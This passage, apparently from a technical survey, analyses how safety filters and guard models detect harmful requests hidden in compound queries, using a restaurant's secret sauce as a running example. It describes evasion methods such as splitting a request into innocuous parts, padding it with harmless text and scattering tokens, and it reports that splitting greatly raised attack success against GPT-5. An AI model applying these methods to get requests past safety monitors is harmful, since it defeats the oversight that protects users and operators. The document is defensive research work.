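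The ShieldGemma model scored 96.9 on one of those sets, which contains jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes, but a ShieldGemma model missed more than 95 percent of the attacks in the test by Rao and colleagues. The two tests used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a guard will handle a restaurant's messages. It is a worse guide to how the guard will handle split requests, since Llama Guard 3 missed most of the joined plans in *AgentHazard*.

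### Reading the protected model's internal states

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared these guards with their own method, HERALD, which has a final classifier of only 288 parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. HERALD uses the hidden state of the last token because that token can draw on everything before it. At each layer l, it computes

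pₗ = (hₗ · vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖),

where hₗ is the hidden state and vₗ is a direction learned from labelled prompts. The direction is the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each group. The result is a cosine similarity.

In harmful prompts, pₗ tends to rise steadily from early to late layers, while in harmless prompts it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD describes the curve with seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise, the share of steps that go up and the layer where it first passes a set level. The 288-parameter network uses these to classify the prompt. The directions take more space than the network. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, they contain 131,072 values and take up about 262 kilobytes, which is still far smaller than a guard model.

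HERALD's average F1 ranged from 84.7 to 89.3 across the four models it was used with. The paper claims that HERALD beat all four guards on the jailbreak set with every model, but its table supports this only for OLMo2-7B, where HERALD scored 98.4 and the best guard scored 96.9. With the corrected average for Llama Guard 3, HERALD no longer leads overall either. It still comes close to an 8-billion-parameter guard with almost no extra computation. It also needs little training data. Its F1 on one test set was between 77 and 84 with 100 labelled examples per class, and between 84 and 87 with 1,000.

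On seven collections of harmless prompts, HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 1.4 percent on average. These averages include code and mathematics problems, none of which it flagged. On Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, it flagged between 2.9 and 6.1 percent. A restaurant's messages are more like those instructions than like mathematics problems.

Mohammad and Bayazıt explain the rising curve by saying that the purpose of a jailbreak prompt emerges gradually. The curve rises with depth in the network, not from one question to the next, so it does not show intent distributed across a query. They did not test prompts whose parts were all harmless alone. They also concede that HERALD would miss harm that the model can recognise only after extended reasoning, because it computes its score before the model starts to write. A model might need such reasoning to connect the red jar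 with the house sauce.

In a test of dilution within a single prompt, adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered F1 from 86.3 to 81.5. For a variant that uses the highest pₗ over all layers, F1 fell only from 85.9 to 83.8. These prompts resemble an embedded request followed by filler, so a similar loss is likely for compound queries of that form.

HERALD suits a company that hosts its own model, because it needs access to the model's hidden states. A restaurant that uses a model through an online service usually can't see them. Switching models also requires learning new directions.

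### The whole query, each part, or overlapping segments

Scoring the whole query takes one run of the classifier and lets it connect the jar questions if it has learned to, but harmless material may dilute the score. Scoring each part separately removes the dilution, since a request for the recipe is no longer scored together with a menu and a spreadsheet. However, the classifier then can't detect that two parts belong together.

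A program can split a query at question marks and line breaks, but it would miss the boundaries in a sentence that joins three requests with commas. Overlapping segments don't require finding these boundaries, and the coverage rule for windows gives the longest passage that is certain to fit in one segment. A segment behaves much like a single part if it is short, and much like a whole query if it is long enough to hold all three jar questions.

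Scoring parts or segments produces several scores, and the filter has to combine them. The usual choice is the maximum. The ready-made classifiers in Rao and colleagues' pipeline block a prompt if they flag any one of its overlapping chunks, and *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes the same rule. If the parts have scores s₁, …, sₖ and the threshold is t, the filter flags the query when

max(s₁, …, sₖ) > t.

Under Sun and colleagues' definition of distributed intent, every part of the query passes the filter when checked alone. Every sᵢ is therefore at or below t, and so is their maximum, which means that a filter using the maximum has zero recall on distributed intent. This is true for any training method or model size, as long as the classifier scores each part by itself.

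The mean has the same limit because an average cannot exceed its largest value, but a sum can. The table uses invented scores to compare the rules on four queries to the restaurant.

| Query | Scores of the parts | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Sum above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded request (menu, formula, recipe) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three jar questions | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
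| One question from the guest with the nut allergy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Twelve questions about opening hours | 0.05 each | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With the maximum and a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches the embedded request but misses the jar questions. Lowering the threshold below 0.2 would catch them, but it would also catch the allergic guest. The mean dilutes the embedded request's score from 0.90 to 0.33. The sum ranks the jar questions well above the allergic guest, but it ranks twelve questions about opening hours even higher because each additional part adds to the total. Any threshold on the sum that flags the jar questions therefore also flags the questions about opening hours.

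The last column corrects for length by subtracting 0.05, the typical score of a harmless part, from each score before adding. In the table, a threshold of 0.3 then separates the two harmful queries from the two harmless ones. The correction works less well on long messages because real scores vary. Suppose the scores of harmless parts average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and vary independently. The corrected sum of 12 parts then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √12, or about 0.17, so few harmless queries reach 0.35. With 50 parts the standard deviation is 0.35, and about one harmless query in six would score as high as the jar questions.

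The correction also lets users lower the total by adding harmless parts. Adding ten especially bland parts that score 0.01 each reduces the sum by 0.4, which brings the jar questions down to −0.05. A plain sum can't be diluted this way, but it raises the scores of long harmless queries.

The company could instead score groups of parts. If two of the jar questions are enough for a decent cook, the filter only needs to score every pair. A query with the three jar questions and ten about opening hours has 13 parts, which make 78 pairs or 286 groups of three. A linear classifier can handle that many runs, but a guard model would need a lot of compute. The classifier also still has to recognise a pair of jar questions as harmful.

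Scoring the whole query avoids the choice of a combining rule, but a classifier learns to connect the parts only through training. The training examples should include compound queries with distributed intent, and benign controls such as a new cook's questions about several unrelated jars. It is sensible to run the classifier on both the whole query and each part, and to flag the message if any score is high. The part scores help catch an embedded harmful request that the surrounding text would dilute, while only the whole-query score can detect distributed intent.

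### Separating or summarising the text before scoring it

Some designs change the text before the classifier scores it. Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, assume that a malicious prompt consists of a benign component p_b and an adversarial component pₐ, and try to pull the two apart. They aim to make the mutual information between the components small:

I(pₐ; p_b) = H(pₐ) + H(p_b) − H(pₐ, p_b),

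where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero when knowing one component reveals nothing about the other. A request for the sauce recipe and the translation of a menu come close to that.

The system turns the prompt into embeddings and compresses them into 128 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a small, regular code. It also builds a graph whose nodes are tokens or phrases and whose links are weighted by similarity. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix indicates how easily the graph would split in two. A small four-layer network classifies the prompt from the code and the graph measurements. If it classifies the prompt as adversarial, the system removes or rephrases the offending component and passes the rest to the language model. A guest who asked for a translation and the recipe would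 still get the translation.

Fang and Fang report a detection accuracy of 92.3 percent and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, averaged over three datasets, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. Without the autoencoder, accuracy fell to 82.7 percent and the false positive rate rose to 6 percent. Without the graph measurements, accuracy was 85.3 percent. On 1,000 new attack prompts that used paraphrase and disguise, the full system reached 89.7 percent.

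These scores deserve some caution. For two of the three datasets, the paper cites works whose titles describe a survey and a defence method, so it is hard to know which prompts the system was tested on. The formula for training the autoencoder has no term that determines which half of the code holds the adversarial component. The improvement in accuracy may come from having more features, whether or not the components separate.

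Even if the separation works as described, it suits only embedded requests. The graph for an embedded request should split easily into menu, spreadsheet and sauce. The graph for a harmless query about a menu, a spreadsheet and opening hours should also split easily, so the classifier still has to judge the intent of each piece. The jar questions have no adversarial component to remove, since each one is acceptable alone. Fang and Fang did not test compound queries of either kind.

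Summarising removes padding more directly. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2024) studied prompts for image generators in which a language model had wrapped an inappropriate description in a harmless story. The dataset has 940 prompts, at most 100 of them inappropriate. It includes harmless prompts wrapped the same way, so a classifier could not succeed just by spotting the story. One model wrote a short summary of each prompt, and a second classified the summary.

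Cooper and colleagues trained a small encoder on the original prompts, and it reached an F1 of 94 percent on the inappropriate class. When they trained and tested it on summaries of the prompts from another small model, its F1 rose to 98 percent and its recall rose from 92 to 100 percent. The test set had only about two dozen inappropriate prompts, so the higher recall means it caught roughly two more. With summaries from OpenAI's GPT-4o, its F1 stayed at 94 percent.

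GPT-4o gained more when Cooper and colleagues used it as the classifier. Its F1 rose from 49 to 81 percent with its own summaries. The gain came entirely from precision, which rose from 33 to 83 percent, while recall fell from 96 to 79 percent. With summaries, GPT-4o flagged far fewer harmless stories but missed some inappropriate prompts that it had caught before. The models are old, but this trade-off is a reason to measure recall and false positives separately when a filter includes a summary step.

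For an embedded request, a good summary would be "The user wants a menu translated, a spreadsheet formula and the house sauce recipe", which leaves the classifier little padding. In a query with twenty parts, though, a short summary might omit the recipe. For the jar questions, a faithful summary would be "The user asks what is in the red jar, in what ratio the kitchen mixes it and how long the cooks heat it", which is no more suspicious than the original. Here the summary helps only if the summariser infers the purpose and writes "The user wants to know how to make the contents of the red jar". Liao and colleagues' instruction to name the likely task before giving a verdict requires that inference, but they gave the instruction to large general models.

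### Requiring several windows to agree

Taking the maximum also causes false alarms, because one alarming word can decide the verdict. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, address this in a probe, a linear classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. An earlier version let the highest-scoring windows dominate. He and colleagues train theirs on the average of the eight highest windows:

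z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest-scoring windows, with K = 8.

The penalty for uneven window scores applies only to harmless examples. Applying it to harmful ones too tended to make detection worse, because evidence of harm can be in separate parts of the text.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the new probe improved recall by 35.55 percent relative to strong earlier probes. The test exchanges between users and assistants were about biological and chemical weapons and averaged about 3,000 tokens. On shorter exchanges about general high-stakes topics, with about 300 tokens each, the new probe was only slightly better than the earlier sliding-window probe. Compound queries are usually closer to the shorter length, but He and colleagues did not test them specifically.

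The restaurant would get fewer false alarms from words like "recipe" in harmless questions. He and colleagues tested for this problem with 448 harmless prompts, including crossword clues and requests to correct spelling, that contained alarming biological terms. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main test. The new probe still did better than the earlier sliding-window version on the two models for which the paper gives the difference.

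Neighbouring windows can agree without the parts of the query agreeing, because the windows move one token at a time. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, which can all come from a single sentence. The average also cannot exceed the highest window score, so if every window scores below the threshold, the average does too. On live text, the probe uses a running average that gives each new window a weight of 0.1, and the same limit applies.

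A probe has an advantage over a classifier that reads text segments in isolation, because the protected model's activations at the last jar question already reflect the two earlier questions. If those activations also capture how the three questions combine, the windows near the end could score high. Nobody has tested this on questions like these, and the probe would need training examples in which the harm emerges only from the combination. He and colleagues also warn that a user who knows about the probe could add harmless material to dilute its signal.

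### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, is the only one of these methods with a guarantee beyond test scores. It runs an ordinary harm filter on the original message and on every version made by a permitted deletion of tokens, and it flags the message if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request P when it appears alone, and a user inserts up to d tokens into P to produce a longer message Q. Deleting the inserted tokens turns Q back into P. If the method checks every text formed by deleting up to d tokens from Q, one of those texts is P, so the method flags Q. This holds for any inserted text, including text designed to confuse the filter. Recall on the altered requests is therefore at least as high as the filter's recall on the originals.

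In the embedded request, eleven words come before "give me the recipe for the house sauce". Deleting words one at a time from the start leaves only the bare request after eleven deletions. If the filter flags that sentence, it will catch the embedded request however harmless the opening is.

The cost depends on where the user may have inserted text. If all of it is at one end of the message, d + 1 checks are enough. If it forms one block anywhere in a message of N tokens, the method needs up to

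1 + Σ (N − i + 1), summed from i = 1 to d,

which comes to 1,811 checks for a message of 100 tokens and a block of up to 20. If the inserted tokens may be scattered, the number grows much faster. Allowing only three scattered tokens in a 100-token message already requires 166,751 checks. A compound query may have harmless parts before and after the harmful one, so deleting whole parts would be more practical than deleting tokens. The guarantee then covers only added material that consists of whole parts.

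Deleting words can also create requests that nobody made. Removing the first and last words from a guest's question, "Is the recipe for the house sauce gluten-free?", leaves "the recipe for the house sauce". A filter that flags this phrase would also flag the guest's question.

The guarantee depends on the message containing text that the filter already flags as harmful. An embedded request contains such text by definition, but the three jar questions do not, because deletion can remove words but never add "recipe" or "sauce", and any single question that remains is harmless. If the filter already flagged the three questions when they appeared together, erase-and-check could find them among questions about opening hours. But erase-and-check cannot make the filter flag them, so it offers no guarantee for distributed intent in general.

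*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Time-lock puzzles are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

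## Detection rates when a request is split, and split further

A user can split a request by asking smaller questions, without any cryptography. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, provides the fullest measurement of how this affects detection. In its tests the parts are separate messages, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to a compound query.

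### How the study chose and labelled its questions

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. They started with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite them into more harmful questions on the same topics. Each new question had to pass three filters:

1. Several strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer, which suggests that the answer is correct.
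2. Safety-trained Claude models refused it.
3. Weaker models that anyone can download got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The first filter left 4,042 questions, the second 1,227 and the third 50, all in biology. The paper's main text gives 4,800 candidates, but the stages in its appendix add up to 7,500. A separate set has 15 questions on cybersecurity.

For the detection test, a small language model split both the new questions and the original WMDP questions into parts. A part counts as unsafe if it came from a new question and safe if it came from WMDP. The parts are labeled this way because leading models usually refuse the new questions, whereas two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of the WMDP questions.

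Suppose the restaurant's assistant is allowed to explain how to make an ordinary tomato sauce but not the house sauce, and users ask about each recipe one piece at a time. In the equivalent test, the detector receives one piece, such as "How long do the cooks heat it?", and must decide which recipe it came from.

The safe parts serve as benign controls because they have the same form and similar topics. This makes the test harder than filtering the restaurant's traffic, where many harmless messages are about bookings and opening hours. Each part is labeled by the question it came from, not by its own content. If every part of a harmful question were innocent, a detector that reads one part at a time would do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. A higher AUC means that the splitting left traces of the harmful aim in the parts.

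### Scores on single parts

Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, where one deceptive prompt contains the whole question. The safe prompts in the jailbreak test were jailbreak versions of WMDP questions, so the guard could not score well just by recognising the jailbreak style.

Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the guard on 20 percent of the safe and unsafe prompts. Its AUC rose to 0.76 on split questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks. They also applied Platt scaling, which converts scores into probabilities with an S-shaped curve. Platt scaling doesn't change the AUC because it keeps the scores in the same order, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

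These conditions favoured the defender, because the same small model wrote both the training prompts and the test prompts. They may have favoured the defender even more than intended, because the paper describes the training share as a percentage of prompts, not of questions. If parts of one question ended up in both the training and test sets, the guard could have learned to recognise that question instead of harmful aims in general.

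The protected models refused more than half of the parts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 42 percent and GPT-5 answering 48 percent. Claude models helped choose the questions, which partly explains Claude's refusals, but GPT-5 had no role in the choice. Many of the parts therefore still looked objectionable on their own. A better detector than Llama Guard 3 could probably have found more of them, though a more skilful split would leave less for any detector to find.

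### What these scores mean at a usable false positive rate

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including some that flag half of all harmless messages. An operator needs to know the recall at a low false positive rate. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

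AUC = Φ(d/√2) and recall = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the threshold's distance above the harmless average. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, z is 2.33, and for 10 percent it is 1.28.

| Test | AUC | d | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split questions, guard as released | 0.60 | 0.36 | 2% | 18% |
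| Jailbreaks, guard as released | 0.71 | 0.78 | 6% | 31% |
| Split questions, fine-tuned guard | 0.76 | 1.00 | 9% | 39% |
| Jailbreaks, fine-tuned guard | 0.89 | 1.73 | 28% | 67% |

The recall figures are estimates from the formula, not measurements. By these estimates, even the fine-tuned guard would miss about nine in ten parts if the operator allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless messages. Fine-tuning more than doubles recall on split questions at either false-alarm rate, but recall without it is very low.

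Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the difference matters most at low false positive rates. A detector that recognised a fifth of the harmful parts with certainty and guessed at the rest would also have an AUC of 0.60, but its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate would be about 21 percent rather than the 2 percent that bell curves would give. A company comparing classifiers should therefore ask for recall at the false positive rate it can tolerate.

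### Splitting into more parts

The study's evidence that further splitting hides the aim is a plot of hidden states from Llama-3-8B. Brown and colleagues ran the prompts through the model and reduced its hidden states to two dimensions with UMAP, which places similar items near each other. Jailbreaks appeared near the refused questions, while most parts of split questions appeared near harmless WMDP questions. Splitting a question into more parts made the parts look more harmless. UMAP plots can distort distances, and the paper gives no AUC for different numbers of parts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

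The sauce example shows why the direction is plausible. "What is in the red jar?" could become "Is there vinegar in the red jar?", "Is there mustard in it?" and so on, and each of these is closer to what a guest with an allergy would ask.

Splitting a harmful question into more parts also made attacks more successful when GPT-4.1 answered the parts. Brown and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it led to the right answer to the harmful question. Against GPT-5, asking directly produced the right answer 1.3 percent of the time, while the best splitting method produced it 50.6 percent of the time with at most 12 calls per question.

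On the ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers directly, splitting gave worse results than just asking. Some information is lost when a question is broken up and the answers are recombined, so splitting helps only when the model would refuse the direct request.

A compound query lets a user send every part of a split request in one call, but each additional part gives the filter another chance to flag something. If a filter scores the parts separately, catches 9 percent of harmful parts, and makes errors on them independently, it flags a three-part request with a probability of 1 − 0.91³, or about 25 percent. For a 12-part version to have the same probability of being flagged, the recall per part would have to fall to about 2.3 percent. Additional parts also increase false positives. At a false positive rate of 1 percent per part, the filter would flag about 3 percent of harmless three-part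 queries and 11 percent of harmless 12-part queries.

If every part of a split request scores below the threshold, adding more such parts doesn't increase the risk that one will be flagged, because the highest score is still below the threshold. But extra parts can make the whole message more conspicuous. A classifier that reads the questions together can recognise an attempt to get a recipe more easily from a dozen questions about one jar than from three.

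*AgentHazard* gives some support for checking the parts of a task together. Detection rose as the guards read more steps. Llama Guard 3 flagged 12 percent of the tasks with two steps joined and 22 percent with three, while the largest Qwen3Guard went from 4 to 10 percent. However, this test showed the guards more of a fixed plan rather than dividing the plan more finely. It had no harmless plans for comparison, so some of the rise could come from guards flagging longer texts more often. Plain splitting is also only one of the benchmark's ten strategies. Others use false pretexts or encoded text, and one states the aim openly.

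### Dilution and the window over recent messages

Instead of making the harmful parts smaller, a user can surround them with unrelated harmless questions. In a message history, this leaves the score of each harmful part unchanged but reduces precision. If π is the harmful share of all messages, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Brown and colleagues report the precision of single-message detection on split questions at 90 percent recall. The formula also gives the false positive rate from these two figures.

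| Harmful share of messages | Precision | False positive rate implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | about 60% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | about 56% |

The false positive rate hardly changes, apart from rounding. Precision falls sharply because there are fewer harmful messages to find among the false alarms. The paper's table has a column headed "FPR", but each value in it equals one minus the precision, which is the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of harmless messages that get flagged.

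A classifier that reads several messages together could recognise the aim behind them. Brown and colleagues tested a rolling window, which shows the classifier only a user's most recent messages. They assume the window holds about 30 messages, since 32 messages of 1,000 tokens would fill a 32,000-token input. The window worked well when half the messages were harmful, which is also the mix in the harder version of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. If only one message in ten is harmful, a window of 30 contains three harmful messages on average. If only one in 100 is harmful, the window usually contains none, because newer harmless messages push the earlier harmful ones out.

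### Keeping the most suspicious messages

To prevent this loss, Brown and colleagues replaced the rolling window with a buffer. The fine-tuned guard scores each message as it arrives, and the system keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring messages, however old they are. A model then reads these messages together, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether to flag the user.

With the fine-tuned Llama Guard as the final judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.86 means a recall of about 21 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate and 60 percent at a 10 percent rate. The larger model gained much more, which suggests that collecting evidence is of limited use unless the judge can connect it. The comparison also switches from judging single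 messages to judging users, so the gain is not due only to the buffer.

The buffer depends on harmful parts scoring higher than most harmless messages, and the fine-tuned guard ranks them only moderately well. If a user has sent one harmful part and 399 harmless messages, the part must outscore about 92.5 percent of the harmless ones to enter a buffer of 30. At an AUC of 0.76, the chance of that is about one in three by the bell-curve estimate. The study's harmless messages were close in topic to the harmful ones, so the chance would be higher if the harmless messages were about something unrelated, such as opening hours.

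In the paper's appendix, diluting harmful messages with harmless ones appears to barely reduce the buffer's precision. At 90 percent recall, precision stays between 13 and 19 percent, even when only one message in 4,000 is harmful. One reason is that the buffer flags users, and harmful users do not become rarer when they send more harmless messages. The extra messages do make harmful messages a smaller share of the total, which can lower precision when single messages are flagged.

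The study's histories contained at most 400 messages. If the appendix used the same histories, then at the most extreme ratio, one harmful message in 4,000, about nine in ten harmful users would have sent no harmful messages, so the buffer would have had nothing to find. A recall of 90 percent would then mean that the system flags nearly everyone. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that dilution still causes many more false alarms for every classifier they tested.

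The buffer also needs a stable account for each user. Sun and colleagues object that attackers can spread their questions over several identities, a problem that does not arise with a compound query.

### What carries over to a single compound query

When a filter scores each part alone, splitting a request more finely has the same effect within one compound query as across separate messages. The classifier receives the same words, such as "Is there vinegar in the red jar?", whether they arrive as their own message or as the fourth item in a list.

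Dilution also affects compound queries. Harmless questions can lower the score if the filter scores the whole query at once. If it scores each part separately, they only add chances of a false alarm, as harmless messages do in a message history.

Losing earlier messages is rarely a problem, since a typical compound query is much shorter than 30 messages of 1,000 tokens. It becomes a problem when the text exceeds the classifier's input limit or when the filter scores it in windows too short to include the related questions together.

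A compound query also gives the defender several scores for the same possible aim. The filter can average them and set a separate threshold for the average, which varies less than a single score. If each part has a distance d between harmful and harmless scores, and the scores of two parts in the same query have a correlation ρ, then the distance for the average of k parts is

dₖ = d·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

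At an AUC of 0.76, d is about 1. Averaging the scores of six parts would raise the AUC to 0.96 if the scores were independent, but only to 0.82 if their correlation were 0.5. Parts of one query usually share a topic, so their scores are likely to be substantially correlated. Adding harmless parts or splitting the request more finely would reduce d, and with it the benefit of averaging.

The buffer could also be applied to a single query. A program could score the query's 13 parts and pass the five highest-scoring ones to a larger model. This would remove most of the questions about opening hours and leave the jar questions side by side. Brown and colleagues did not test this on single messages, and the method would still depend on the small classifier ranking the jar questions above most of the others.

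### Dilution inside one text

Other studies have measured dilution within a single text, though mostly with harmful material that is recognisable on its own. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They asked three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick out the harmful sentences. Recall fell as the lists grew. The models performed best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and they detected explicit harm more reliably than implied harm.

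Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested the models on one sentence at a time. Llama-3-8B caught 98 percent of the toxic comments, but only 28 percent of the comments it flagged were toxic. When the sentences were in lists, it caught fewer harmful ones, but the share it flagged was closer to the share that was actually harmful. This suggests that scoring each part of a compound query alone would find more embedded requests than scoring the whole query, but would also cause more false alarms. The study provides little evidence about distributed intent, because its harmful sentences do not depend on one another.

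Detection can depend heavily on how a detector combines its scores. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector that gives each token a harm score and averages the scores. When harmless sentences were added to a harmful prompt, the average fell from 7.86 to −3.8, below the original threshold. Harmless prompts scored about −24. With the threshold lowered to −18, the detector flagged every diluted prompt, even with 256 added sentences, and had a false positive rate of 1 percent.

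That result may be less reassuring than it looks, because as the filler grows, the average approaches the filler's score, which was near 0 in this test and so above −18. The detector might also flag a long message made up entirely of such filler, unless the filler scored that high only because it followed a harmful request.

The paper's second solution gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

s = Σₜ wₜsₜ, with wₜ = exp(τsₜ) / Σᵤ exp(τsᵤ),

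where sₜ is the score of token t and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Suppose three tokens of a recipe request score 6 and 97 tokens about the menu score −2. The plain average is −1.8, but the weighted score with τ = 1 is 5.9. With 997 menu tokens, the plain average is −2.0 and the weighted score is still 5.2. In the paper's test, the weighted score remained far above the threshold with 256 added sentences. Like the maximum, however, it can never exceed the highest token score, so it helps with an embedded request but not with parts that all score low.

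Extra text can also change a guard model's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document to the input made five guard models change some of their verdicts. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, suggests from selected examples of missed requests that long fictional stories diluted the signs of harm, but its analysis does not measure how often this happens.

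### Direct tests and the remaining gap

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests embedded requests directly. It compares 33 systems that monitor language models, including small classifiers. Some of the prompts contain one harmful request among harmless entries on subjects such as cooking and gardening. The benign controls have the same structure, with a harmless request in place of the harmful one.

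PIGuard and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detected fewer than 7 percent of these embedded requests. Lakera Guard detected 92 percent and LLM Guard 52 percent, but both also flagged between 41 and 64 percent of the benign controls. LLM Guard was therefore at best slightly better than random flagging. A restaurant using either would have to review about half of its harmless compound queries.

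These five products look for jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions. Waibl and colleagues conclude that such detectors respond more to the form of an attack than to the harm in the request. The benchmark ran most specialised systems only on their main task, so it did not try embedded requests on the guard models built to recognise harmful content.

One of those guards, the largest Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9 percent of plainly harmful requests in *BELLS-O* and wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones. In *AgentHazard*, the same guard flagged 16 percent of the joined plans. The gap does not measure the effect of splitting alone, because *BELLS-O* counted borderline verdicts as harmful and the two benchmarks cover different kinds of harm. But it does show that a high score on complete requests is weak evidence of how well a guard detects split ones.

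*Prompt Overflow* (2026) reports results for Prompt Guard, a small classifier, run in sliding windows over a single text. Overlapping windows cut its misses from 60.5 to 49.5 percent when the malicious text was in one place, which fits the coverage rule. The classifier missed every case when the malicious text was scattered, because no short window contained enough of it.

There appear to be no published tests of n-gram windows on either kind of compound query, or of small intent classifiers on a compound query with distributed intent. For n-gram matching, much of the answer follows from the earlier arithmetic. Filler does not hide a listed phrase, and the jar questions do not match that phrase however finely a user splits them. How often real users phrase an embedded request in listed words remains unknown.

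The indirect evidence on classifiers is good enough to predict that recall should fall when a user splits a request or surrounds it with harmless text, and that giving the parts together to a capable model should recover some of the loss. It can't predict a recall figure for the restaurant, so the company would need its own test. For example, it could split recipe requests into 3, 6 and 12 parts, mix each version with 0, 10 and 30 harmless questions, and pair each with a benign control. With 100 independent harmful queries per combination, a measured recall of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

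## Counting false alarms and setting the threshold

A filter that scores a long message window by window can go wrong at every window. With 50-token windows and a stride of 25, a 500-token query has 19 of them. Suppose each window has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering on harmless text, and the windows err independently. The chance that the filter flags a harmless query is then

1 − 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 1.9%.

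However the errors are related, the chance of a false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the window rates, which is also 1.9 percent. If all 19 windows always erred together, the chance would be 0.1 percent.

In n-gram matching, overlapping windows often falsely match the same text. Suppose the false matches come from a harmless stock phrase of five words. The phrase fits inside one or two windows with a stride of 25, and inside 46 of the 451 windows with a stride of 1. At either stride, a false-match rate of 0.1 percent per window means that about 1 percent of harmless queries contain the phrase. The smaller stride therefore flags the same queries more times but adds hardly any new false alarms.

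Unlike an n-gram check, a classifier produces a new score each time the window moves, because each position cuts the text in a different place. A window that ends just before the last word of "Is the recipe for the house sauce gluten-free?" may look like the start of a request for the recipe. A smaller stride makes such misleading cuts more likely.

The company should therefore count false alarms per query. It can take the highest window score from each harmless query and choose the threshold from those maxima, which accounts for the overlap between windows without assuming they are independent. The resulting false-alarm rate holds only for queries with a similar mix of lengths. A threshold chosen on one-line questions will cause more false alarms on long messages. The company could set a higher threshold for long messages, but this would lower recall on them, and padding a request would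 help a user get it past the filter.

Combining checks can also increase false alarms. An n-gram list that flags 0.2 percent of harmless queries, a whole-query score that flags 0.5 percent and a part score that flags 0.3 percent will together flag up to 1 percent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors on single harmful requests. With each monitor set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, the best pair flagged 1.8 percent. It missed 108 of 344 softly worded requests that the protected model answered, while the best single monitor missed 153. Most of this gain came from allowing more false alarms, since the single monitor missed only 116 when Karne loosened its threshold to flag the same 1.8 percent of harmless prompts.

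Scoring both the whole query and its parts could still help despite that result, because Karne's monitors all received the same complete request. A whole-query score can detect intent that is split across the parts and that no part score can detect. Given the result, though, the company should compare any combination of checks with a single check at the same total false positive rate.

### When almost every message is harmless

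Suppose one query in 10,000 is harmful and the filter has a recall of 80 percent. The table shows what happens over a million queries, 100 of them harmful.

| False positive rate | Harmful queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

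The false positive rate would have to be about 0.008 percent for half of the flags to be correct. The lower rows of the table also look better than they would in practice, because a stricter threshold usually reduces recall.

At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the limit that Pramod and colleagues used in their benchmark, reviewers would see about 1,250 false alarms for each correct flag. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors on a test set where harmful cases are common, but it is too loose for deciding whom to block when harmful cases are this rare.

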